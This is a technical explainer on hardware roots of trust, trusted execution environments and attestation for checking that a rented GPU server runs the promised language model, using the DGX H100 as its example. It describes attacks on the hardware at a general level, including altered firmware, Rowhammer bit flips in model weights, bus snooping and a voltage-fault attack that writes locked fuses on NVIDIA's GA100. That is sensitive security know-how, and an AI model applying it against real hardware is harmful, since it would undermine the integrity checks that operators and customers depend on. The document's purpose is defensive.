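# Hardware roots of trust, trusted execution environments and runtime verification of AI computation

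## What has to be trusted when an accelerator runs a model

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). People who use a large language model rarely own the accelerators that run it. They send a prompt over the internet, receive text back, and rely on the provider's account of everything that happens in between.

Three kinds of mechanism can replace some of this reliance with evidence. A hardware root of trust is the fixed circuitry, first code and secret keys that a chip's later checks depend on, and it can show what firmware the chip started with. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-enforced boundary that keeps other software, including the machine operator's, from observing or changing what happens inside. Runtime verification checks that a particular output came from running particular weights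 (the numbers a model learned in training) on a particular input. A server can pass one of these checks and fail the others, so it matters that discussions of "trusted AI chips" tend to conflate them.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible work on AI security by importance. Confidential computing (running computations inside TEEs) came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights came eighth.

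Suppose an operator rents an eight-GPU server from a data-centre company and sells access to a language model on it. The operator publishes a hash of the model's weights and claims that every answer comes from exactly those weights. The verifier is the customer, or an auditor working for the customer, who wants to check this claim.

### Hashes, signatures and keys

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, commonly 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash under the functions in current use. Anyone with a copy of the weights can hash it and compare the result with the hash the operator published.

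That published hash is a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights in advance without revealing them, so the operator cannot later claim to have meant a different model. A bare hash can reveal short, guessable data such as a prompt, because an outsider can hash every likely candidate and look for a match. The usual remedy is to hash the data together with a secret random number.

A measurement is also a hash, which a machine computes from the code, configuration or data it loads and records as evidence. A match between a commitment and a measurement is only as trustworthy as the part of the machine that took the measurement.

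A measurement needs a digital signature because a remote customer otherwise cannot tell whether someone made it up. The signer holds a private key. Anyone can have the matching public key and use it to confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact message, but the signature does not show that the message is true.

A device key is a private key that belongs to a single chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how NVIDIA's H100 GPU handles its device key. NVIDIA burns the key into fuses during manufacture, only one security processor on the chip can reach it, and a chain of certificates ties the matching public key to NVIDIA. A customer who accepts the key trusts NVIDIA's word that it exists in a real GPU and nowhere else. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) also uses "digital signature"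 loosely, for the authentication tag on encrypted traffic between CPU and GPU. Both ends of the link share the key that makes the tag, so either could have produced it, and the tag proves nothing to a third party.

The trusted computing base of a security claim is everything that must work correctly for the claim to hold. A part is "trusted" in this sense if it could break the claim, whether or not it deserves trust. Tracing a request through an ordinary server shows how large this base is.

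### The route of a request

This section uses the DGX H100, a complete server sold by NVIDIA, as an example of the operator's machine. NVIDIA says it contains eight H100 GPUs with a total of 640 GB of memory, two 56-core Intel CPUs, 2 TB of system memory and ten network cards. The example assumes for now that nobody has turned on any special protection.

The customer's encrypted prompt arrives at one of the network cards. As Gu and colleagues explain, these cards use direct memory access, which lets them read and write the server's main memory without going through the CPU. A card with hostile firmware can therefore reach prompts, answers and weights in any memory that the host's settings leave open to it. A data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor cores and operating system, gives an attacker more resources. NVIDIA's *Core Components* shows BlueField-3 DPUs on the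 routes to the storage and management networks of the newer DGX B200, though in a mode where they act as plain network cards.

The host CPU is the next component that has to be trusted. The operator's serving program decrypts the prompt there and splits it into tokens, and the driver, the host software that controls the GPU, passes the job on. The weights also went through the host earlier, from disk to main memory to the GPUs. Whoever controls the operating system, or the hypervisor that divides the machine into virtual machines, can read and change all of this data. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) point out in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that such an attacker can get the data without a sophisticated attack on the accelerator, because the data comes from the host. Once the data is on an unprotected GPU, the host's administrators can still freely read and modify the GPU's control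 registers and memory, according to Gu and colleagues.

PCI Express (PCIe), the link between CPU and GPU, moves up to 64 GB a second in each direction on the H100, according to NVIDIA. It is a convenient target for an attacker with physical access to the machine. Engineers routinely debug new hardware with bus analysers, and Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how one sits between host and GPU and records everything that crosses the link. Gu and colleagues treat the link as vulnerable to both snooping and tampering.

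A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units that do the computation and a few small processors that manage them. NVIDIA publishes so little about these processors that Gu and colleagues had to infer their roles from patents and from the traffic between driver and chip. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) checks the signatures on firmware before the GPU System Processor (GSP) starts. The GSP then sets up the chip and manages its resources. SEC2 can decrypt and verify incoming data, and is the only one that can access the device key. Copy engines move data in and out of GPU memory. According to an NVIDIA talk, the FSP produces the GPU's signed reports, but according to the company's patents, SEC2 does. The difference matters little for security because both are inside the trusted computing base. Code on these processors controls what enters and leaves GPU memory, so hostile firmware there could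 read or alter weights, prompts and results.

The weights sit in plaintext in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because the arithmetic units need the actual numbers. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the GPU, and each H100 has 80 GB of it. Because an attacker has no exposed bus to probe, some threat models treat HBM as no less trustworthy than the chip itself, as Lee and colleagues report.

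A large model does not fit in one GPU's 80 GB of memory, so each of the eight GPUs holds a share of it. They exchange intermediate results over NVLink, a direct connection between GPUs. In the layout NVIDIA describes, NVLink runs at 900 GB a second through four switch chips. The switches also contain arithmetic units, which, NVIDIA explains, combine numbers from several GPUs on the way through. A switch therefore changes data as part of its normal work, and a faulty or hostile one could spoil an answer even if every GPU did its part correctly. In the eight-GPU protected mode of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVLink traffic is unencrypted. The later Blackwell generation encrypts it, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

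The answer returns over PCIe to main memory and leaves through a network card. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is off this route but can still reach most of it. It is a small separate computer on the motherboard, with its own network port, that lets technicians repair the server remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a login to the BMC gives "full system access to everything in the node", including screen and keyboard, power, and firmware updates for the motherboard and the GPUs. Cisco's guide to one of its GPU servers also lists virtual media and boot control, which let a remote administrator start the machine from a different disk image. On the DGX H100, the BMC stays available even when too many power supplies have failed for the server to boot.

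### Five failures

Any of five things can make the operator's claim false or the service unsafe. The first is altered firmware. Gu and colleagues' threat model includes an adversary who flashes the GPU's start-up firmware (VBIOS) or gets in through the baseboard management controller (BMC). The driver gets much of its information about the GPU from firmware, so altered firmware can falsely report that the machine is healthy.

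The host may read the prompts without leaving a trace in the answer. Prompts are also exposed before they reach the server. Many applications use a relay or router, a service that forwards requests to several model providers and has access to the full request and response in plaintext (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, 2026). In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays from the outside. They had to exclude whether relays store conversations, because a relay can keep a copy and still return a correct answer.

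The weights may change after loading, while the file on disk still matches the published hash. An administrator can write to the memory of an unprotected GPU. In attacks such as Rowhammer, a program repeatedly accesses neighbouring rows of memory cells until bits flip. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, sketch a chain in which a crafted prompt triggers a bug in a software library, the bug is used to flip bits in the memory that holds the weights, and the model gives wrong results. The chain illustrates how known attacks could combine, but they did not carry it out. The last step is plausible, though, because Lee and colleagues cite work in which small changes to a network's weights dramatically changed its predictions.

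In the fourth failure, the operator saves money by serving a smaller model than promised, or a quantised one, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits to take less memory. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether a classifier could detect quantisation from the output text alone. They trained classifiers to separate the output of four open models from that of their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 texts from each version. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing. The same kind of classifier had reached about 98% in earlier work on telling different models apart.

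An operator can also cheat only some of the time. If it sends a share *p* of requests to the promised model and the rest to a cheap one, the customer sees outputs from the mixture

P(y|x) = p · P_promised(y|x) + (1 − p) · P_cheap(y|x),

which comes closer to the honest distribution as *p* approaches 1. Low rates of substitution save money while leaving most responses untouched, and *API-TAIL* (2026) treats them as the hard and economically relevant case. Honest operators complicate the auditor's work further, since they choose their own sampling settings and system prompts and seldom document them.

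Field measurements have the same problem. Wu and colleagues flagged nine of the 20 relays they tested because answers to knowledge questions differed from those of the official model, and seven of the nine were among the ten relays that undercut the official price. But changed instructions or cached responses could produce the same pattern, so the test cannot identify which model ran. In a second round 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 relay–model pairs had gained or lost their flag. Cai and colleagues found that tests on the probabilities a model assigned to its words work better where operators reveal them, but many operators do not. Outside testing can raise a suspicion about the operator in the example, but it is poor at confirming or ruling out that suspicion.

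Finally, somebody may alter the answer after it leaves the GPU, in host memory or at a relay. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) stresses that a correct model does not prevent this tampering, because it happens after generation. It is unclear how common it is. Wu and colleagues confirmed no injected content in 3,332 responses to harmless coding and setup requests, but four relays returned tool calls (instructions for the customer's software to act on) that the request had explicitly forbidden. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* refers to an earlier measurement study that documented abuse by routers.

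### Three questions and four adversaries

The failures fall under three questions: what started, who can interfere, and what was computed. A root of trust, with start-up checks on firmware signatures, addresses the first and so helps against altered firmware. A TEE addresses the second and can block the host's access to prompts and loaded weights. Runtime verification addresses the third, which covers model substitution. A machine with genuine firmware and a working TEE can run a cheaper model as well as the promised one, so neither of the other mechanisms helps against substitution unless someone has also measured the weights that were loaded. An altered answer involves both the second and third questions. A TEE can protect the answer inside the server, and a runtime check can expose a later change if the customer compares the text that arrived with the text that passed the check.

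The strength of any of these answers depends on who is attacking. Banerjee and colleagues grade attackers by access, from remote use of a service, through privileged software and reading hardware counters, up to physical possession. For the rented server, naming the parties is more useful.

Another tenant is the weakest of these attackers. A tenant on shared hardware can compete for resources and try to infer what the victim is running. When one operator rents all eight GPUs, little hardware is still shared, and the greater concern may be the previous tenant, who might have left malicious code in the firmware.

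The operator's software is a far stronger adversary, since it includes everything from the serving program down to the operating system and any hypervisor the operator controls. NVIDIA's stated goal is to protect the code and data in a virtual machine from the host, which in a cloud means protecting the party that rents the machine from the party that runs it. In the example, the operator is the renter, and its claim is the one that needs checking. The customer benefits from this protection only if the evidence also covers the operator's own software inside the virtual machine, a condition that the marketing of confidential computing tends to obscure.

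The hardware's owner, here the data-centre company, has physical access and can attach a bus analyser, swap a GPU or remove one. An operator with its own servers is also the owner. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's design should stop basic physical attacks, such as devices inserted on the PCIe or main-memory bus, but they put sophisticated ones out of scope. Gu and colleagues give opening the chip package to probe the HBM as an example of a sophisticated attack, and judge it difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Neither design goal covers an owner who cuts the power.

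The chip vendor designs the circuits, installs the device key, signs the firmware and issues the certificates. It could build in a hardware trojan, a hidden circuit that misbehaves on a rare trigger, and Lee and colleagues note that a carefully designed one can escape post-manufacture tests. Outside suppliers of design blocks and the factories that make the chip could also insert one. A signature from the device key cannot expose a dishonest vendor, because the vendor installed the key. A verifier who distrusts the vendor needs a check that runs on someone else's hardware, or one whose result does not depend on trusting any hardware.

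## How a hardware root of trust works, and where its guarantee ends

An attacker who has altered a server's firmware also controls what the server reports about its firmware. A program that checks the firmware could also have been altered, as could any program that checks that one. This chain of checks has to end at a part that everyone accepts without a check, which engineers call a root of trust.

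The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *roots of trust* as reliable hardware, firmware and software that perform "specific, critical security functions", and more briefly as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), the draft of a guideline that NIST finalised in 2018 as SP 800-193, adds that a root differs from other critical parts because nothing can detect its misbehaviour. Calling a part a root of trust, like calling it part of the trusted computing base, does not show that it deserves trust, and Regenscheid leaves that responsibility with the vendor.

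A root of trust can be software, but a vulnerability in any layer beneath that software could undo its protection. NIST's *Roots of Trust* says that a small set of highly reliable components should therefore provide stronger assurance. In hardware, these components are usually a read-only memory (ROM) that holds the chip's first instructions, circuits that compute hashes and check signatures, and fuses that hold keys and settings. Each fuse stores one bit, which changes permanently when the fuse is blown.

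### One name for several jobs

Segall writes in *TPM 101*, a set of course slides, that "trust always has an associated verb". When a machine produces evidence about itself, the verbs are measure, store and report. A root of trust for measurement computes the first hashes. A root of trust for storage keeps hashes and secrets where ordinary software cannot alter them, and a root of trust for reporting signs the hashes for outsiders.

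On many servers, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores and reports the measurements. A TPM is a security component, often a small chip on the motherboard, that follows a specification from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group. The group's *TPM 2.0 Library* lists version 185, from March 2026, as the latest. Segall stresses that the TPM is not the root of trust for measurement. That role normally belongs to the main CPU, which runs its first code after a reset and sends the hashes to the TPM. If this first code sends the hash of clean firmware and then runs something else, the TPM stores and signs the wrong value even though it is working correctly.

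Regenscheid focuses mainly on keeping firmware uncorrupted, which requires other roots of trust. The root of trust for update contains a signature-checking algorithm and a public key, or the hash of one, and determines whether new firmware may replace the old. The root of trust for detection checks for corrupted firmware, and the root of trust for recovery restores a good copy.

The phrase "a root of trust" on a data sheet could mean any of these. Trusted Computing Group's *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?* lists trusted boot, measurement, secure storage, reporting and verification as functions of a single component. The customer renting the server mostly needs measurement, storage and reporting, because they produce evidence that can be sent outside the machine. Update, detection and recovery matter more directly to the server's owner, who could otherwise be left with eight unusable GPUs.

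### Secure boot and measured boot

Suppose the server's CPU starts three pieces of software after its ROM code. A is the motherboard firmware, B is the bootloader that finds and loads the operating system, and C is the operating system's kernel.

With secure boot, each stage runs the next only if its signature is valid. At power-on, the CPU starts executing code at a fixed address in ROM. This code copies the next stage, A, from flash memory and hashes it. A comes with a signature and a public key, and the chip's fuses hold a hash of the manufacturer's approved key. The ROM code first checks the key against the fuses, then uses the key to check A's signature. If both checks succeed, A runs. A then checks B, using keys that A carries, and B checks C. A failed check stops the machine or sends it into recovery.

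With measured boot, each stage hashes the next and sends the result to the TPM before running it. The ROM code does this for stage A, A for B, and B for C. Measured boot doesn't stop bad code from running. Osborn and Challener (2013) describe it as a way to verify that nothing has changed before the operating system starts, but somebody still has to compare the recorded hashes with the expected ones, called reference values.

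Secure boot and measured boot differ in how they handle an old version of boot software with a known flaw. The vendor signed both the old version and the corrected one, so a signature check alone accepts both. Measured boot records a different hash for each, so a customer who knows the correct hash can reject the old version. If the operator installs its own kernel without a valid signature, secure boot blocks it, while measured boot runs it and records its hash.

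Secure boot protects a machine without anyone having to check it, but gives a remote customer no evidence that it was enabled. Measured boot provides that evidence, which is useful only if someone examines it. A server can use both, and should if its operator makes claims about it to outsiders.

### The extend rule

A boot can produce many more hashes than a TPM has room for, so the TPM combines them in a few platform configuration registers. Each register is the length of one hash. That was 20 bytes in the older TPM 1.2 that Osborn and Challener describe, and it is 32 bytes with the SHA-256 hash function. Software cannot set a register to a value of its choice. It can only ask the TPM to extend the register with a measurement *m*:

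new register = H(old register || *m*)

Here H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the hashes of A, B and C, and let the register start at r₀, a string of zeros. The boot then produces

r₁ = H(r₀ || *a*)

r₂ = H(r₁ || *b*)

r₃ = H(r₂ || *c*) = H(H(H(r₀ || *a*) || *b*) || *c*).

If B had run before A, the register would have finished at H(H(H(r₀ || *b*) || *a*) || *c*), a different value. Adding the hashes together would have given the same total in either order. The order matters for security because code that runs early controls later measurements.

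Suppose an attacker has replaced B with a malicious bootloader whose hash is *b′*. A measured the bootloader before running it, so the register already holds r₂′ = H(r₁ || *b′*) when the malicious code takes control. The code can extend the register any number of times, but to hide its presence it would have to find an *x* for which H(r₂′ || *x*) equals the expected result r₃. With a 256-bit hash and no shortcut, this takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Restarting the server clears the register, but then A measures the malicious bootloader again.

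Osborn and Challener justify this by assuming that the hash function is one-to-one, so that each register value stands for a unique sequence of extensions. No function from long inputs to 32 bytes can be one-to-one, but the argument needs only the weaker property that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.

The protection runs only from earlier code to later code. A malicious A could record the honest *b* and then load something else. A verifier could still detect A, because the ROM code measured it first, and should disregard every entry after a wrong value for *a*. If the ROM code is malicious, none of the entries can be trusted.

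Nobody can recover the individual measurements from r₃, so the machine also keeps a log of them. The verifier applies the extend rule to each log entry in turn and checks that the result matches the register. The log can be stored in ordinary memory because any edit would produce a mismatch.

### DICE: keys that depend on firmware

Many small processors have no TPM. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), another Trusted Computing Group standard, achieves something similar with less hardware by making a chip's keys depend on its firmware.

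The manufacturer gives each chip its own random secret, U, typically in fuses. At power-on, the ROM code hashes the first mutable code, meaning the first code that an update can change. Call this code L. The ROM code then computes a new secret, the compound device identifier (CDI):

CDI = HMAC(U, H(L))

HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key as input, so nobody without U can compute the result. DICE permits other one-way functions in place of HMAC. The hardware then blocks all access to U until the next reset. L receives the CDI and can derive a signing key from it. L can also compute a CDI for the code it loads in the same way, using its own CDI in place of U.

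If an attacker changes a single bit of L, the chip produces a different CDI and therefore a different key. The attacker's code cannot derive the old key because that requires U, which could no longer be read when the code started. Measured boot uses one key to sign whatever hashes the registers contain, whereas in DICE the ability to sign with a particular key is itself evidence of which firmware the chip loaded.

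A legitimate update also changes the key, so the new key needs a new certificate. The usual solution is a second key that stays the same across updates and certifies each replacement. If a bug in L leaks the CDI, an attacker can keep signing as L indefinitely, because DICE always derives the same CDI from the same chip and firmware. Fixing this requires patching L, which changes the key, and having verifiers reject the old one.

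### The boot chain of a Hopper GPU

The H100's security processors start one after another. Gu and colleagues take the order from an NVIDIA engineer's post on the company's developer forum: an external root of trust if the board has one, then the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and SEC2. They reconstruct the steps up to the GSP as follows.

1. The external root of trust, a Microchip controller called the CEC1736, checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP's own boot ROM checks it as well.
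2. NVIDIA's driver on the host takes two signed images from its installation files and puts them in unprotected host memory. One is the GSP's first mutable code and the other is the resource manager, which is the GSP's main firmware.
3. The driver sends the FSP the address of the first image, together with its hashes, public keys and signatures.
4. The FSP copies this image, verifies the signature and allows the code to run.
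5. The GSP's first mutable code copies the resource manager into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it.

The untrusted host delivers the firmware, but a hostile host gains little from this. If it withholds or corrupts an image, the GPU does not start properly. Swapping an image after the check would not help either, because the GPU checks and runs its own copy. Delivery by the host also lets NVIDIA update GSP firmware with driver releases, which leaves a growing number of old versions with valid signatures.

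The GPU follows the DICE pattern to derive its attestation key, which signs its reports. It combines a secret fused into the chip with measurements of specific firmware, and its permanent device identity key signs a certificate for the resulting key.

Parts of the chain remain unclear. Gu and colleagues could not observe how the GSP starts SEC2, because the hand-off happens inside the chip. The driver's code suggests that on the later Blackwell generation, SEC2 can start the GSP instead. Gu and colleagues also write that only SEC2 can access the device identity key, yet they tie that key's certificate to the GSP's boot ROM. These two statements are hard to reconcile without NVIDIA's documentation.

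Open designs avoid this problem. Caliptra and OpenTitan publish their hardware descriptions and ROM code, so outsiders can search them for flaws. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched Caliptra in 2022 as a block of circuitry and firmware that a designer can build into a CPU, GPU or other accelerator. It measures the first firmware and derives keys using the DICE method. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners launched in 2019, began as a design for a separate root-of-trust chip. *Firmware Resiliency*, part of the open OpenPRoT specification, takes its aims of protection, detection and recovery from SP 800-193.

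NVIDIA helped to found the open project Caliptra, but the chain on the H100 runs through NVIDIA's own processors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which examines how states could check each other's use of AI chips, lists well-vetted open-source hardware for secure boot, and its adoption in leading AI chips, among the open problems. It also lists the problem of checking that a scan of a chip's physical layout matches the published description. Without such a check, a state could read the entire design and still not know whether the factory followed it.

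### Criteria for a working root of trust

A buyer or auditor can turn most of this into tests. The first test is whether any update, debug port or fuse setting can change the chip's first instructions, which requires finding out where they are stored. Regenscheid's looser rule permits a changeable root if the device authenticates every change. An immutable root is easier to reason about, but any mistakes in it are permanent. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes Starbleed, a 2020 flaw in the encryption of a family of reconfigurable chips now sold by AMD. The researchers who found it said only replacing the chip would fix it.

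Each chip also needs a unique key that no software outside the root can read. An auditor can test uniqueness from outside by comparing public keys, which should differ even between chips with identical firmware, but needs a laboratory to test whether the private key is safe. TechRadar reported that in 2021 researchers at TU Berlin used voltage faults to extract keys from the security processor in AMD's EPYC server CPUs. Anyone with a copied key can sign from any machine, and the signatures look genuine until the vendor revokes the certificate.

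In an unbroken chain, every stage is checked or measured before it runs. The direct test is to alter one byte of each firmware image in turn and see whether the preceding stage refuses the altered image or records a new hash. On an H100, an outsider can try this with the images the driver delivers, but not easily with the hidden hand-off to SEC2.

A complete server needs many such chains. Regenscheid writes that a system has tens or hundreds of microcontrollers with their own firmware and may need several independent roots. Some devices have no root of their own and rely on another device, which requires a secure channel between the two. The GPU's boot chain covers neither the network cards nor the baseboard management controller (BMC). Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* lists BMC and motherboard firmware among the things SP 800-193 is meant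 to protect.

To test rollback protection, the auditor tries to install an old, validly signed version with a known flaw. The device should refuse unless someone with authority approves. Regenscheid mentions a user's physical presence as one possible form of approval, and excludes remote consoles because malware or a distant intruder could use them. This rules out approval through the BMC. Relying on physical presence also favours whoever can touch the machine, and Regenscheid warns that devices with a local override are exposed to rogue administrators, which for the rented server means the data-centre company's staff.

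To test recovery, an evaluator corrupts the active firmware and checks whether the device detects the corruption and restores a good copy. Regenscheid requires that the root of trust for detection survive a successful attack on the firmware. Automatic recovery can reinstall the version that the attacker exploited, so that the attack and recovery repeat, and it can overwrite evidence that investigators would need.

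### Where the guarantee ends

A device could pass all of these tests and later run an attacker's instructions, because secure boot and measured boot identify code only when it loads. If an attacker then exploits a bug in that code, the file's signature remains valid and the recorded hash does not change.

A signature from NVIDIA shows that NVIDIA released the code, but released code has bugs, including the code on security processors. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* mentions a June 2026 paper in which Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, defeated stack protection in the security coprocessor of an NVIDIA GPU. Stack protection is meant to stop an attacker from using a memory bug to take control of a program, and breaking it does not require a forged signature.

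Some vendors use "root of trust" for a component that also tries to close this gap. Rambus, which sells such designs, describes one in Semiconductor Engineering that periodically hashes known contents of the accelerator's memory to detect tampering. It also decrypts a signed model, checks the signature and the hash, and loads the model only if they match. A chip can meet every criterion above without these functions. A buyer who sees the term should ask which version the vendor means, because the H100's boot chain covers firmware but not the weights.

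All these mechanisms also assume that the circuits behave as designed, but someone with physical access can make them malfunction. A voltage fault does this by deliberately disturbing a chip's power supply. In late 2026, TechRadar reported that a researcher known as Kate had used one to write locked fuses on NVIDIA's GA100, the chip inside the A100 accelerator. The A100 belongs to the Ampere generation, which preceded Hopper.

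Her target was the CMP 170HX, a card that NVIDIA introduced in 2021 for cryptocurrency mining. It contains the same GA100 chip with much of its memory and many of its arithmetic units disabled. Writing the fuses restored an 8 GB card to as much as 80 GB and enabled 120 to 126 of the chip's 128 blocks of arithmetic units, compared with 108 on an A100. The underlying design flaw, according to Kate, is that blowing more fuses on the GA100 can relax restrictions. Since nobody can reverse a blown fuse, a safe scheme lets each additional one only tighten them.

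The attacker must have the card, physically modify it and make adjustments for each unit. Kate puts the time at one to 48 hours per card, and a mistake is permanent. Of ten cards she examined, one had only 64 GB of healthy memory. She also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed the circuit board for the attack, so a lack of specialist knowledge may be less of a barrier than it used to be.

Her claim that an unlocked card is faster than an A100 has weaker support. It depends on one benchmark of ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, in which the card reached about 85.9 trillion operations a second and the A100 about 72.5 trillion. The benchmark does not measure the tensor cores, which do most of the computation in neural networks. She also has not tested memory error correction or the feature that partitions a GPU among several users, and NVLink does not yet fully work.

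For a root of trust, the ability to write fuses that the manufacturer had locked matters far more than the speed, because chips often keep secure-boot settings in fuses too, such as approved keys and minimum firmware versions. TechRadar's account does not establish whether the flaw reaches any such settings on the GA100, and it does not describe a stolen device key, a forged report or an attack on a Hopper chip. Kate published the work on her blog after telling NVIDIA and after another researcher had independently found the same problem. NVIDIA has not commented publicly, and it can do little for cards already sold because the flaw is in the silicon.

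Chip makers can build in some resistance to physical attack. AMD has announced three Versal "TR" parts, which are reconfigurable chips for uses such as defence systems and data-centre networking. AMD bonds a second piece of silicon, which contains sensors, to the main one so that it covers the whole back. According to TechRadar, the chip will not boot if someone tampers with this shield or removes it. AMD says the two pieces have a "cryptographic binding" but has not explained the term. It may mean that an attacker cannot substitute another shield. The parts also have an improved detector for voltage faults and a new one that catches faults on two supply lines at once.

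AMD states in a footnote that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof", and that the Versal shield protects only against specified methods of physical attack. The details are in product documentation that the public product page does not link to. The announcement does not change the threat model of AMD's EPYC server CPUs. In 2025, the company placed voltage faults outside the threat model of a desktop processor that researchers had attacked. Independent laboratories cannot test the Versal shield until samples arrive, which AMD expects in the second half of 2027.

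## What an attestation report proves about a running model

Attestation makes the measurements held in a register on the operator's server useful to a remote customer. The device signs them, and someone elsewhere checks the signature and compares the values with the expected ones. The customer in the example wants to know whether an answer came from the promised model, but most of what the hardware signs concerns firmware.

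### Attester, verifier and relying party

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines terms for the parties involved in attestation. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as RFC 9334. The document is informational, so no device has to conform to it, but its terms help in working out who trusts whom. The attester, here the operator's server, produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence. The relying party acts on the result, for example by sending or withholding a prompt. The customer can be both verifier and relying party.

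The verifier needs two more parties. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the device can produce trustworthy evidence, for instance by certifying its key. A reference value provider supplies the measurements the verifier should expect. NVIDIA plays both roles for the GPUs in the example, and it is also the verifier if the customer uses its Remote Attestation Service. This arrangement still protects the customer from the operator, but not from NVIDIA's mistakes.

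Evidence can reach a verifier by two routes. In the passport model, the attester obtains a result from the verifier and shows it to relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and passes it to the verifier. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, uses both for its Model Vault Encrypted service. On Intel CPUs, Intel's Trust Authority appraises the evidence. On AMD CPUs, a proxy on the customer's side appraises it, which removes an outside party but relies on Cohere's proxy software.

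### One exchange, from random number to key

Suppose the operator's serving program now runs in a confidential virtual machine, such as one built with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the host cannot read it. The customer has an encrypted file of prompts and will release the key only to a machine that passes the check.

1. The customer generates a fresh random number, or nonce, and sends it to the virtual machine. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, a guide for one type of network device, specifies 32 bytes.
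2. The CPU signs a report on the virtual machine, and each GPU signs a report on itself. Every report includes the nonce.
3. The customer follows the certificates from each signing key up to the manufacturer's root certificate, and asks the manufacturer whether it has revoked any of them.
4. The customer checks the signatures and nonces, then compares the measurements with reference values.
5. If everything matches, the customer encrypts the file's key to a public key that the virtual machine generated and put in the CPU's report.

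The nonce stops the operator from replaying a report it saved before changing the software. The public key in step 5 prevents a machine in the middle from passing on another machine's genuine report and receiving the key meant for that machine.

Birkholz and colleagues describe the same procedure for protecting a model, in which the owner releases the decryption key for the weights only to a device that passes attestation. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that a verifier does nothing for security if it only logs reports that nobody reads, so some action has to depend on the result.

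### The protocol between host and device

Inside the server, the GPU and many other devices exchange these messages using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). DMTF, an industry body for systems management, defines the current version, 1.4, in its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). ISO/IEC has since made SPDM an international standard in its *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

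On the H100, the requester is NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine, which sends requests to a responder on the GPU System Processor (GSP). They first agree on a protocol version, capabilities and algorithms. The requester can then fetch the certificate chain, challenge the device to prove that it holds the private key, request measurements, and set up an encrypted session.

The signature on the measurements covers the conversation as well as the values. With *V* for the opening negotiation, *q* for each request for measurements and *a* for each answer, the device signs

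*L* = *V* || *q*₁ || *a*₁ || … || *q*ₙ || *a*ₙ.

The requester builds its own *L* from the messages it saw and checks the signature against it. If somebody on the link changed a request, removed an answer or tampered with the choice of algorithms, the requester's *L* differs from the signed one and the check fails.

Signatures are optional, and a requester can save time by asking for one only at the end. An unrelated message sent partway through resets *L*, so the final signature no longer covers the earlier answers. DMTF therefore recommends verifying the signature before using any measurement.

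SPDM also lets a device report its debug state, including whether anyone has used an invasive debug mode since the last reset or since the device left manufacturing. A verifier that compares only firmware hashes would miss such debugging, because a debugger can change a running device without changing the firmware it loaded.

### What the GPU and CPU each report

Gu and colleagues extracted the H100's reports and certificates and found a chain of five certificates, of which the GPU supplies the bottom two and the driver the other three. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier uses these to fetch the right Reference Integrity Manifests, which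 are signed files of reference values, from NVIDIA. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a stricter order for Blackwell, in which the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. On the H100, the driver and GPU negotiate their shared secret earlier, while the GPU is starting up.

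According to NVIDIA, the manifests cover fixed hardware settings, firmware, the state of the hardware during initialisation, some runtime state, microcode that the driver loads onto the GPU, and a signed block of proprietary data. NVIDIA's list does not include model weights. Many records in the manifests have only generic, numbered names, so a verifier can confirm that a value is one NVIDIA approves without learning what it describes.

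The "driver" measurements in an NVIDIA GPU's attestation report can be mistaken for measurements of the kernel driver. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports loading a modified kernel driver and finding that GPU attestation still passed. A reply explains that the GPU signs measurements of the firmware that the driver delivers to it, and that NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". The driver holds the session keys that protect traffic to the GPU, so a malicious driver could leak all of that traffic while the GPU's report still passes verification.

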